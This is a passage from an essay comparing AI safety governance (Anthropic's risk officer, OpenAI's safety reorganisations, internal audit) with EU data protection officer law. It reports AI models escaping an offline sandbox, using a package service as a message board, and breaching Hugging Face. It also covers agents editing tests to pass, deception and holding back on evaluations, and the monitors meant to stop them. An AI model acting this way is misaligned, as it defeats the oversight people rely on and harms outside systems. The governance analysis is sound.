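The governance rules also allow the RSO to hold another job. People cite this post more often than any other as a dedicated AI risk officer, but it has been a second job for a senior executive. In 2024 it passed from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, who was working on the policy, reported to Kaplan. Under the DPO rules this would look like a conflict of interest,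 since a chief science officer who has helped decide how to build a model would have to judge whether it is safe to release. The defence is that a senior scientist can tell a good test from a bad one, while an officer without that background would have to trust the researchers.

The officer's power also depends on the rules the officer enforces, which have become looser. Anthropic used to commit to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations unilaterally. The company argues that if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the world may end up less safe. But an RSO who wants to block a release now has fewer firm commitments to cite.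 The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

Some of the checks around the officer have grown stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. After the policy's first year, the company also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses had created no more than minimal risk, which may be right, but the company was assessing its own conduct.

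On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that a leading developer can stop releasing models, but it is a poor test of the RSO's independence because a chief executive who wants to pause releases does not need an officer to require it.

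### What other developers have promised

Few of Anthropic's competitors have described a comparable post. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first overall with 34%, and the median was 18%. Scores varied widely across internal oversight arrangements.

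| Arrangement | Anthropic | OpenAI | Highest score among the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Risk committee of managers | 0% | 0% | G42, 90% |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% | OpenAI, 90% |
| People who can challenge management's decisions | 25% | 50% | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% |
| Central function that coordinates all AI risk work | 0% | 0% | NVIDIA, 50% |
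| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | Microsoft, 50% |

The central function that Sethaphanich and SchianodiCola recommend barely exists in the twelve companies' policies. Eight of the companies scored zero for an executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 (an AI company in Abu Dhabi) each got 25% for roles that resemble one. NVIDIA got 50% for mentioning teams that manage risk, without explaining exactly what they do.

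Anthropic's 75% comes with a reservation because Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the RSO belongs to the first line or the second. They read an earlier version of the policy, but the current wording still mixes the two. The RSO approves releases, which is a first-line power, but also oversees the policy and looks into complaints, which is second-line work. The power to approve releases should probably place the RSO in the first line.

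OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's dangerous abilities and recommends next steps to the company's leaders, who may also decide without it. The group lacks a DPO's legal protection, and its role is advisory, whereas the post Anthropic set out in writing has the power to decide.

These scores measure written promises, so a company with a strong risk officer and a vague policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its policy describes, that they looked for commitments without assessing their quality, and that scoring involves judgement.

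### Schuett's case for internal audit

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), by Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the three lines model to companies that develop advanced AI and sets out in more detail which part of a company should do each job.

The first line consists of the people who build the models. In a medium-sized laboratory, each research lead would manage the risks of their own project, and one executive, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientist, would have final responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting that responsibility between executives because that would dilute it. The second line consists of risk managers and lawyers who support the researchers and question their work. Schuett sorts legal teams by their powers, placing lawyers who are responsible for compliance in the first line and those who only write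 opinions in the second. The same test would put the RSO's approval power in the first line.

Schuett only partly supports a dedicated office. He thinks a large technology company should expand its existing risk team's remit, because a separate AI risk team could make it unclear who was responsible. A smaller laboratory usually has no risk team, so it could either create one or assign the work to particular people. He also doesn't want companies to give the second line role to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely think of risk management as their job.

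Schuett most wants AI developers to have an internal audit office, the third line. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) starts with the board's situation. Most directors work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee. An internal auditor can check what the directors hear because the auditor answers to the board, not to those executives.

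Suppose a developer's policy requires researchers to test every new model for the ability to help hackers, and the risk team confirms each time that they did. A year later the auditor picks five releases and reads the original test records. In two of the releases, the researchers had given the model far less time than the policy specified, which made it look weaker than it was. The risk team had checked only that a test took place. The auditor reports this to the board, which can demand new tests and ask why nobody noticed.

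Schuett adds that an internal auditor could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Outside auditors can do some of this work, but they may lack context, companies hesitate to show them secret research, and their visits give only a snapshot. He therefore wants companies to have both kinds of auditor. He also warns that internal audit can slow work down, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who are good enough to spot a bad practice. Critics in other industries complain that auditors arrive too late or side with management.

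The evidence for the wider model is thin, as Schuett admits. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed the three lines, but he found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Internal audit has a little more support. One survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany found that managers whose units had been audited perceived a larger fall in risk than other managers did. However, the survey measured perceptions in a small sample, and none of the participants were building advanced AI.

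*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses the practical choices a developer faces. The developer has to decide what auditors should examine beyond the models and how much technical information to show them. It also has to choose between its own staff and outsiders, balancing secrecy against independence. Finally, it has to set a schedule that keeps audits relevant without interrupting work too often.

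An internal auditor has much of a DPO's independence and also reports directly to the top of the organisation. But the GDPR requires an organisation to involve its DPO before it decides, while an auditor mostly examines what others have already done. If a model could do irreversible harm soon after release, an accurate audit report a year later is of limited use.

### AI officers in public bodies

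Fontys ICT, a Dutch university of applied sciences, wanted an AI officer after trying to manage without one. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes a six-month pilot in which 300 users reached many companies' models through a single university system. The engineers who ran the system also decided, informally and without written criteria, which models to offer, who could use the expensive ones, and when data could leave the European Union. Nobody was assigned to watch for changes in the vendors' terms, and the arrangement worked partly because those terms did not change during the pilot.

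Huijts and Suilen concluded that no existing job fully covered the work. The engineers could judge a model but had no authority to set the university's priorities, while administrators and privacy officers had that authority but could not check a vendor's technical claims. They propose an AI Officer, or a small team, with the power to approve or reject models and a direct line to the university's leadership. The pilot shows that someone has to do this work, but it did not include an AI Officer, so it cannot show that one would do it better.

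Unlike a DPO, the proposed officer would choose the models, help plan the budget and encourage teachers to use AI while also coordinating compliance. The DPO's conflict-of-interest rule forbids this combination.

Chief AI officers in US federal agencies face the same tension between promoting AI and policing it. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, told each agency to name a chief AI officer to coordinate its use of AI, promote innovation with it, and manage its risks. The Trump administration replaced those instructions in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which kept the post and put more weight on speeding up adoption. Many of the officers already held another post, such as chief information officer or chief data officer.

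The conflict is sharpest over waivers. M-25-21 requires agencies to take precautions, such as testing before use, with AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The chief AI officer may waive a precaution for a particular system after finding in writing that the precaution would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. An officer whose job is to spread the use of AI therefore also decides which safeguards a system can do without. The officer must report waivers to the budget office, which gives some protection against careless ones. Combining the roles does have one advantage. The officer hears about new projects early, because colleagues will bring them to the person who can help start them.

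In 2021 the British government consulted on removing the requirement to appoint a DPO, and most of those who responded on that point opposed the change. The government still introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill in 2022, and a revised version in 2023. The bill would have abolished the DPO's role as a protected adviser. Public bodies and organisations whose use of data posed a high risk would instead have had to appoint a "senior responsible individual" from their senior management. That manager could have delegated the tasks, and would have had to do so if there was a conflict of interest.

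A British bill would have replaced the data protection officer (DPO) with a senior manager, who would have had more authority because senior managers are present when the company makes its decisions and cannot easily claim that nobody listened. The risk was that the same manager would also be responsible for the projects that threatened data protection. The bill lapsed when Parliament was dissolved in May 2024 for a general election, and the next government left the plan out of its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The DPO therefore remains in British law, and nobody knows whether the replacement would have worked better.

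### A data protection officer's rights, translated to AI

A company or legislature that wanted a protected adviser for AI could adapt the DPO's position. The author devised the right-hand column below, which does not describe any existing law.

| The DPO's position under the GDPR | An equivalent for an AI officer |
|---|---|
| The organisation involves the DPO early in every issue that touches personal data | The company consults the officer before it starts a major training run or signs a contract for an AI system |
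| The DPO gets resources, and access to data and systems | The officer gets technical staff, computing power for independent tests, and access to models, test records and logs |
| Nobody may instruct the DPO on how to do the job | No executive may tell the officer what to conclude about a model or edit the opinion |
| The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing the job | The company may not dismiss the officer, or cut their pay or shares, because of an opinion |
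| The DPO reports to the highest level of management | The officer reports to the board and can meet it without the chief executive |
| The DPO may not hold a post that means judging their own decisions | The officer may not run research, products or sales, or earn a bonus that depends on a launch |
| The DPO advises on the impact assessment when asked | The officer gives a written opinion on the risk assessment before the company decides on a release |
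| The DPO may consult the supervisory authority | The officer may consult a public AI regulator without the company's permission |
| People may contact the DPO about their data | Users, employees and outside researchers may contact the officer about a model's behaviour |

Some of the data protection officer's powers and protections would be harder to grant to an AI risk officer. At a young AI company, much of an employee's wealth may be in its shares, so even an officer without a launch bonus would gain from a successful launch. Access to unreleased models would make the officer a target for spies. The right to go to a regulator is useful only if the regulator understands the models, and many countries don't yet have one that does.

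Anthropic's RSO has little of this protection. The officer deals directly with the board and is supposed to see that the work gets enough resources, but has no guarantee of tenure or of separation from other jobs. The RSO does, however, have the approval power that is denied in the table.

### Isolation and missing information

A separate office may have strong rights and still know very little. Its staff don't build the models, so most of what they know comes from the people who do. Schuett repeats a warning from research on other industries that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. An AI officer might read that a model passed 48 of 50 safety tests and never learn that the researchers had dropped ten harder tests the week before.

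Colleagues may also see the office as an obstacle and involve it late, which worried the federal privacy officials whom Mulligan and Bamberger interviewed. A company can also close the office, as OpenAI has done with several of its safety teams.

Existing functions can also be isolated, as security was at Equifax. Whether they work in a dedicated office or an existing function, the people responsible for a risk need to be able to find out about it without waiting to be told.

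The Fontys pilot suggests that an officer could track AI use by running a gateway, without relying on departments to declare what they use. Every request to a model passed through the university's gateway, which recorded who used which model and what it cost, but not what they wrote. The gateway also enforced spending limits and blocked restricted models for anyone without approval. Such a gateway would miss staff who used AI through private accounts, and it would help less at a developer, where much of the danger arises before a model reaches any user.

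For developers, the nearest equivalent is a full record of how they build their models. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. A risk officer with access to those logs could compare them with the researchers' summary and find the ten missing tests. The officer would need staff who could understand the findings.

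An office that can block releases also gets more information, because researchers who need its signature have a reason to answer its questions. They also have a reason to present their results favourably. Anthropic's policy of sharing the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees is a partial remedy, since some of them will have worked on the model and can object if the report leaves out something important. An adviser without a veto would need that kind of help even more, because researchers could ignore the adviser's questions and still release the model.

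## The case for placing safety inside research

Some people at AI developers argue that the research department should be responsible for safety, because researchers are the first to see how a model performs on hard tests. The people who know most about a danger would then have to deal with it. These same researchers could also drop ten of the hard tests without telling the risk officer. Only companies that train their own models have this option, so the imaginary insurer could not choose it.

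### What the builders see and can change

Researchers work with a model for months before any reviewer receives it. They read its output during training and notice when its scores rise for a suspicious reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, while a few employees were using it, in ways the company's pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused their access. It then wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A department that only checked existing test results would probably have passed the model.

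Problems found early are also easier to fix. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of tests. In the second week, a researcher notices that the agent sometimes edits the tests instead of fixing the program. The researcher can correct the reward that afternoon, and the agent spends the rest of its training learning better behavior. If a safety office finds the same habit a week before release, it has to argue for delaying the product, repeating much of the training, or adding a filter that catches only some of the edits, while customers are waiting.

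A separate safety team may also be ignored. In 2024 several AI safety experts told The Information, a technology news site, that separating a safety team from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Federal privacy officials had the same worry about fully independent reviewers, and some companies have put privacy staff in their business units for this reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and nobody acts on them.

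### How OpenAI reorganised its safety teams

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has moved safety work into research repeatedly since 2024.

OpenAI started its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways to steer and control very capable AI systems. It promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then folded the team into its broader research arm, as The Information reported at the time.

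The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Fortune (2024) described his resignation as one of a series of departures, many of which it linked to the company's changing position on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had told Fortune (2024) that August that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained.

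OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left the company that summer. In spring 2026 OpenAI reportedly put safety under its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and security under another executive. The spring change is less certain than the others, and Wired's report on the next reorganisation does not mention it.

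That reorganisation came in July. In a memo seen by Zeff, who reported the change for Wired, Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese.

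The last change concerned the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Its leadership had changed often. The company moved one head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that the company advertised the post in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus shares. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to fill the role in February 2026.

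In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and called the change "streamlining". According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which relays that report, the work continued, but different groups took over areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

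OpenAI disputed this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The two accounts differ on whether a team still exists, but in both of them separate senior people handle separate dangers, which matters more to the question of who owns the risk.

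### The company's reasons and its critics

Chen's memo attributed the July change to faster model training and more frequent releases, which had made safety work at OpenAI harder to coordinate. In a statement to Wired, Chen said safety needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". A spokesperson argued that good safety decisions require understanding what a model can do, and that good research decisions require understanding their effect on safety, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Business Insider's coverage. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the later restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

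If a company releases a model every six weeks, a two-week review at the end takes up a third of the cycle, and managers will press the reviewers to shorten it. Reviewers who work inside research can follow the model from the start of training, so they have less left to check at the end.

The best-known critic is Leike, who wrote on resigning in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and repeated the charge to the Financial Times in August 2026. His criticism carries weight because he had led one of the teams in question, though he later joined Anthropic, a competitor.

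However, the 2024 complaint is awkward evidence against integration, because Leike was describing a period when OpenAI still had a separate Superalignment team, with a co-founder as one of its leaders and a public promise of computing power. If safety lost out to products even then, a separate team was not enough to protect it. No reporting line fully corrects for what senior management wants, which is what the complaint was about.

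The Next Web reports that other critics object to the reporting line itself, arguing that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Suppose Jain's staff find that a new model deceives its users in one test out of fifty, and want another month to investigate. Jain takes this to Glaese, who is also responsible for research and may have good reasons to keep to the schedule. If Glaese refuses, the next person up is Chen, who runs research for the whole company. The disagreement could end there without anyone outside research hearing of it. The DPO's conflict-of-interest rule would forbid Glaese from holding both responsibilities.

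Safety findings at OpenAI can leave the research division through the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees what the company's leadership does with the group's recommendations. When an earlier head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down, a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, that the company had consolidated all safety governance under the group. Its chair at the time was Sandhini Agarwal, who left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The group could bring Jain's deception finding to the chief executive and the board committee, but it could not hold back the model on its own.

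The case for placing safety inside research is much stronger for owning a risk than for overseeing it. Researchers learn of risks first and can act on them easily, which is a good reason to make them accountable for what they build. Schuett's version of the three lines model also makes them accountable by putting research leads in the first line. But these advantages don't help when the researchers are wrong or in a hurry. Someone else then has to notice the problem and get their opinion to a person who does not run research.

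### What OpenAI added in November 2026

OpenAI has since written down how a model moves through the company, after a serious failure in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models got around the controls meant to keep them offline by reaching the internet through an internal service for software packages, which they had also used as a message board. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

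OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. The company now divides a model's life into three stages, according to a Japanese news report summarising the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

1. **Research.** Staff train and test the model in an isolated environment with no internet connection. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring here, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out, as a test of the barriers.
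2. **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. The model must first go through tests of its alignment and of how easily the company can monitor it.
3. **External deployment.** Customers get access. OpenAI runs more evaluations beforehand, publishes the results and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. Afterwards it looks for users who misuse the model.

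OpenAI requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model can move to the next stage. If the evidence is inadequate, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. The first review comes before employees start using the model in their work, which partly serves Chen's aim of involving safety early. OpenAI also checks during training how easy a model is to monitor. Cheating is easier to catch when a model's written reasoning reveals the intention to cheat, and an office that saw only finished models would learn late whether it does.

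The Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions at each stage, according to the Japanese summary, and the board committee oversees them. It is therefore unclear how often anyone outside the research organisation takes part in a review.

These reviews are supposed to rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them. A reviewer in late 2026 may therefore receive a much less rigorous document than the term "safety case"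 suggests.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write an off switch into a program. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails. OpenAI has moved its safety teams into research but has kept this power over research jobs central.

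The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. On September 20, an agent in training found a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now stops jobs automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. A subtler sign, such as a model seeming to hold back on certain tests, would still need a person to judge it and accept the loss of training time.

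### Risks that may have no owner

Dividing the Preparedness work by subject could leave some dangers without an owner. This is an inference from the company's public list of roles, and no one has reported it happening.

OpenAI named leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. Its announcement of the Frontier Governance Framework, a document that explains how the company meets legal requirements, lists more dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

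| Risk area in the governance framework | Lead that OpenAI named in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | Cybersecurity |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Biological and chemical |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | None named |
| Harmful manipulation | None named |
| Loss of control | Partly AI self-improvement |

It is hard to tell from the published structure who would have to raise the alarm if a model proved unusually good at talking lonely users out of their savings. An unnamed lead may well exist. The alignment teams presumably handle much of the loss-of-control risk, and Jain could assign manipulation to anybody.

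Risks that combine categories are a more serious difficulty. The July breakout involved hacking, but it was also a failure of alignment and of the company's own security. A cybersecurity lead might ask how well the models could break into a system, an alignment researcher might ask why they tried, and the security staff might ask how they got out. Each could answer correctly without anyone combining the three answers. Similarly, if a model stays just below the danger threshold in both biology and self-improvement, it could be that nobody asks what it could do with the two abilities together.

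A single Preparedness team would have been more likely to notice such a combination, since its members worked on all of these subjects. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group can still notice one, but they depend on what the separate leads send them. An AI officer in a dedicated office would have a similar problem, though asking the leads for that information would be the officer's whole job.

### What the record says about effects

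OpenAI's safety structure is fairly well documented. Safety reports to an executive who also runs research, separate leads handle the main catastrophic risks, and an advisory group and a board committee sit above them. There is much less evidence on whether any of this has made the company's models safer or more dangerous.

OpenAI split up the Preparedness team only weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, as critics have pointed out. The split cannot have caused the breach, because it came at the end of July and OpenAI was already dealing with the breach on July 5. If anything, the breach counts against the old arrangement, under which a dedicated team was responsible for anticipating such events and did not prevent this one.

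OpenAI has also held back models since the split. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company was responding to the breach and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for hacking. Axios called this possibly the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding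 each step.

So the company could still recognise a danger and slow down without a unified Preparedness team. This is evidence for integration, but it comes from an easy case. Hacking is a named category with its own lead. The Hugging Face breach had just made the danger public, and regulators and politicians were asking questions. A safety lead who wanted to delay Astra that month would have had plenty of support. OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision, so it could have come from Jain's staff, from Chen or from Sam Altman, the chief executive.

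The departures are just as hard to interpret. Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left within about two months, and in October OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, who dispute the reasons given. The company lost experienced people who might have challenged a release. But several commercial executives left in the same period, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, so the reorganisation of safety may explain only some of the exits. The Financial Times found staff frustrated by repeated reshuffles. That frustration would be a drawback of reorganising so often even if the final structure is good.

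In August, The Next Web proposed testing the new arrangement by whether OpenAI would announce its next pause itself or somebody else would discover the problem. OpenAI seems to have passed. Its own monitors caught the September escape, and it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and published an account of the incident. A harder test would be a safety lead opposing a release that the head of research wanted, over a danger that had not yet appeared in the news, but OpenAI has not published a case of that kind.

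## Does independence written into law hold in practice?

A safety lead at OpenAI who opposed a release that the head of research wanted would lack most of the protections that European law gives a DPO. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and the resulting court rulings and fines, along with a large survey, give a fair idea of how well those protections work. An employer can weaken a DPO's independence without ordering the officer to change an opinion. It can give the DPO a second job that makes honest criticism awkward, or remove the DPO and cite an unrelated reason. Much of the litigation is about these two practices.

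### Who may hold the post

The GDPR's rule against conflicts of interest does not define a conflict. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) supplied a test in February 2023, in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC*. FC had worked for the German company X-FAB since 1993. He chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees to management. In 2015 he also became DPO for X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries.

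In December 2017 the companies removed FC as DPO at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority. FC sued to keep the post and won in the first two courts. X-FAB appealed to Germany's Federal Labour Court, arguing that one person could not be both DPO and chair of the works council. The Federal Labour Court then asked the CJEU what counts as a conflict of interest.

The regulation expressly allows a DPO to have other tasks, so the CJEU reasoned that a second job is not forbidden in itself. But the employer may not add tasks that could impair the DPO's work, which includes monitoring whether the organisation obeys the law and its own policies. A DPO therefore may not hold a job that involves "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the DPO has to review those choices. National courts must apply this rule case by case, considering the organisation's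 structure and policies.

The Federal Labour Court applied the test in June 2023 and ruled against FC. A works council decides which personal data it will ask the employer for and how it will use them, so its chair would have been reviewing his own decisions. The chair of a works council is not a manager and often opposes management, but that kind of independence did not help FC because the test depends on what a person decides.

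Managers more obviously fail the independence requirement when they also serve as DPO. *Two hats, many clashes*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Matheson, describes Irish and multinational businesses as regularly having a DPO who is also chief operating officer or chief technology officer.

Regulators had started to punish such arrangements before the CJEU ruled. In April 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined a telecoms company €50,000 because its DPO also headed compliance, risk management and internal audit. The company argued that these departments only advised the rest of the business. The authority replied that anyone who runs a department decides how that department itself uses personal data. For example, a head of audit who approves a search of an employee's emails for suspected fraud cannot then judge, as DPO, whether the search was lawful.

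The Belgian case is evidence against combining oversight jobs. The DPO's other posts were all oversight roles, in the second or third line, and the authority still found a conflict. An overseer who is independent of the sales department is still not independent when overseeing their own staff.

The Belgian authority has been more lenient about security chiefs, taking the view that they may also serve as DPO if their security role is advisory. A security chief who recommends keeping login records for six months could probably hold both posts, but one who orders the company to keep them and picks the software that analyses them is deciding how it uses its employees' personal data.

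In September 2022, Berlin's data protection authority announced the largest of the well-known fines, €525,000 against a subsidiary of an e-commerce group. The subsidiary's DPO was also managing director of two service companies in the same group that handled personal data for the subsidiary, so he was supposed to monitor firms he ran himself. The authority had warned the subsidiary in 2021 and found the arrangement unchanged when it checked again, which probably explains much of the amount. An Austrian fine for a conflict of interest was only €5,000.

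The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the DPO rules, so even the Berlin fine was far below the limit. A large company could treat a fine of that size as a minor expense. Losing the arrangement may matter more, because the company has to find a new DPO and can no longer be very confident in the old one's approvals.

### Adding AI oversight to an existing chief's job

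No similar rule covers a company's AI officers in general, but the CJEU's test is easy to adapt. Whoever oversees AI risk should not also decide which systems the company builds or buys, what they are for, or how they work.

A chief information officer who chooses the company's AI tools fails this test, and so does a chief scientist who helps design a model. A general counsel who gives opinions and leaves the decisions to others does better. But the general counsel also defends the company when someone sues it, and a lawyer who has written that a hiring tool is probably unfair will find it hard to tell a judge that it is fair. The EDPB describes a similar problem with law firms that serve as a client's external DPO and then represent the same client in court over data protection.

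The CISO is the hardest case. At the imaginary insurer, security decided how the claims agent works by setting its payment limit, choosing which files it could open and deciding what would pause it. The CISO would therefore be a poor choice to assess afterwards whether those limits were adequate. Under the stricter reasoning of the Belgian fine, even a CISO who never touched the claims agent might have a conflict, because security departments use AI themselves. If the security team bought a system that scores employees for suspicious behaviour, a CISO who oversaw AI risk would have to judge a tool their own staff wanted.

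A company can still make an existing executive the owner of AI risk, but it then needs someone else to provide independent oversight. If nobody else at a small company understands the systems, an outside reviewer is probably the only way to get a second opinion.

In Europe, putting the DPO in charge of AI risk can already create a legal conflict of interest. In the report on its 2023 survey, the EDPB warns that DPOs are increasingly taking on roles related to AI, ethics and data governance, including under the AI Act, and that this may worsen both conflicts of interest and the shortage of resources. For example, if a hospital group makes its DPO chair of the committee that selects AI systems for ranking patients by urgency, it may disqualify that person from serving as DPO.

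### Protection against dismissal

The leading case on dismissal is the CJEU's *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). LH became head of legal affairs at Leistritz, a German company, in January 2018 and its DPO on February 1. In July the company gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource its legal advice and data protection work.

German law goes much further than the GDPR, which bans only reprisals for a DPO's work. A company that has to appoint a DPO can end that person's employment only for a cause serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, and this protection lasts for a year after the person stops being DPO. The lower courts held that a restructuring was not such a cause. The Federal Labour Court then asked whether EU law allowed such strict protection.

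The CJEU held that each member state may add to the GDPR's protection of the DPO, because the GDPR's own rule is meant to protect the DPO's independence, not to govern the whole employment relationship. But the added protection may not prevent an employer from dismissing a DPO who has lost the necessary professional qualities or does not do the job properly. In August 2022 the Federal Labour Court held that LH's dismissal was void.

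The case is useful because nothing in the judgment suggests that Leistritz dismissed LH for her advice. Suppose a DPO writes in March that a new system is unlawful, and in July the company abolishes the post in a reorganisation. Under the GDPR alone, the DPO would have to show that the opinion led to the decision, and a careful employer will not have put that in writing. Under the German rule, the company's motive hardly matters, because it needs a serious cause to dismiss the DPO and a reorganisation is not enough.

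In X-FAB, the CJEU held that national law may not protect a DPO from dismissal if a conflict of interest prevents them from working independently, because keeping them in the post would defeat the purpose of the protection. The DPO can therefore lose the post over a conflict that the GDPR makes the employer responsible for avoiding. An employer could in theory promote a troublesome DPO into a conflicting job and then cite the conflict as grounds for dismissal, although a court that recognised the tactic would probably not allow it.

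An AI company that wanted to protect an internal critic could copy the stronger German version in an employment contract. The contract would have to list the grounds on which the company may end the appointment, and leave out reorganisation. That omission would matter because a reorganisation, whatever its motive, can end a safety post without anyone having to assess the holder's work. OpenAI, for example, has repeatedly restructured its safety teams.

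### What the 2023 survey found

Court cases are about disputes, which most DPOs never have. The best evidence on ordinary working conditions comes from the EDPB's 2023 survey, in which 25 authorities sent questionnaires to 61,962 recipients and received 17,490 completed answers. Organisations sent 15,108 of these and DPOs only 2,382, so about 86% of the answers came from employers reporting on their own treatment of their DPOs.

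The authorities also used different methods. Some sent an anonymous questionnaire to thousands of recipients, while others questioned a few organisations in a formal investigation. The second group reported better compliance, presumably because respondents knew whom they were talking to. The EDPB gave every country equal weight in the medians below, although one authority processed 10 answers and another 10,257.

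| What respondents reported | Median of the national results |
|---|---|
| The DPO works full time | 45.82% |
| Several organisations share the DPO | 33.97% |
| The DPO takes part in decisions on the use of personal data | About 17% |
| The DPO informs and advises on legal duties | 96.51% |
| The DPO monitors how impact assessments are carried out | 69.66% |
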